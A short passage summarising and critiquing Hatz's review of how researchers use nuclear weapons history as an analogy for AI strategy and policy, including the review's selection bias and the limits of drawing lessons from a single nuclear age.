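In the review, Hatz defends the comparison despite the differences between the technologies, arguing that nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing strategy and examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. None of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. But Hatz deliberately selected works that drew lessons from the nuclear domain, so the review can't show how many researchers find the comparison unhelpful. Hatz also notes that the nuclear age happened only once, which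 makes it hard to separate general lessons from accidents.

Hatz adds that AI may change faster than researchers can settle on the right nuclear comparison. The lag figures can likewise change before a policy based on them takes effect.
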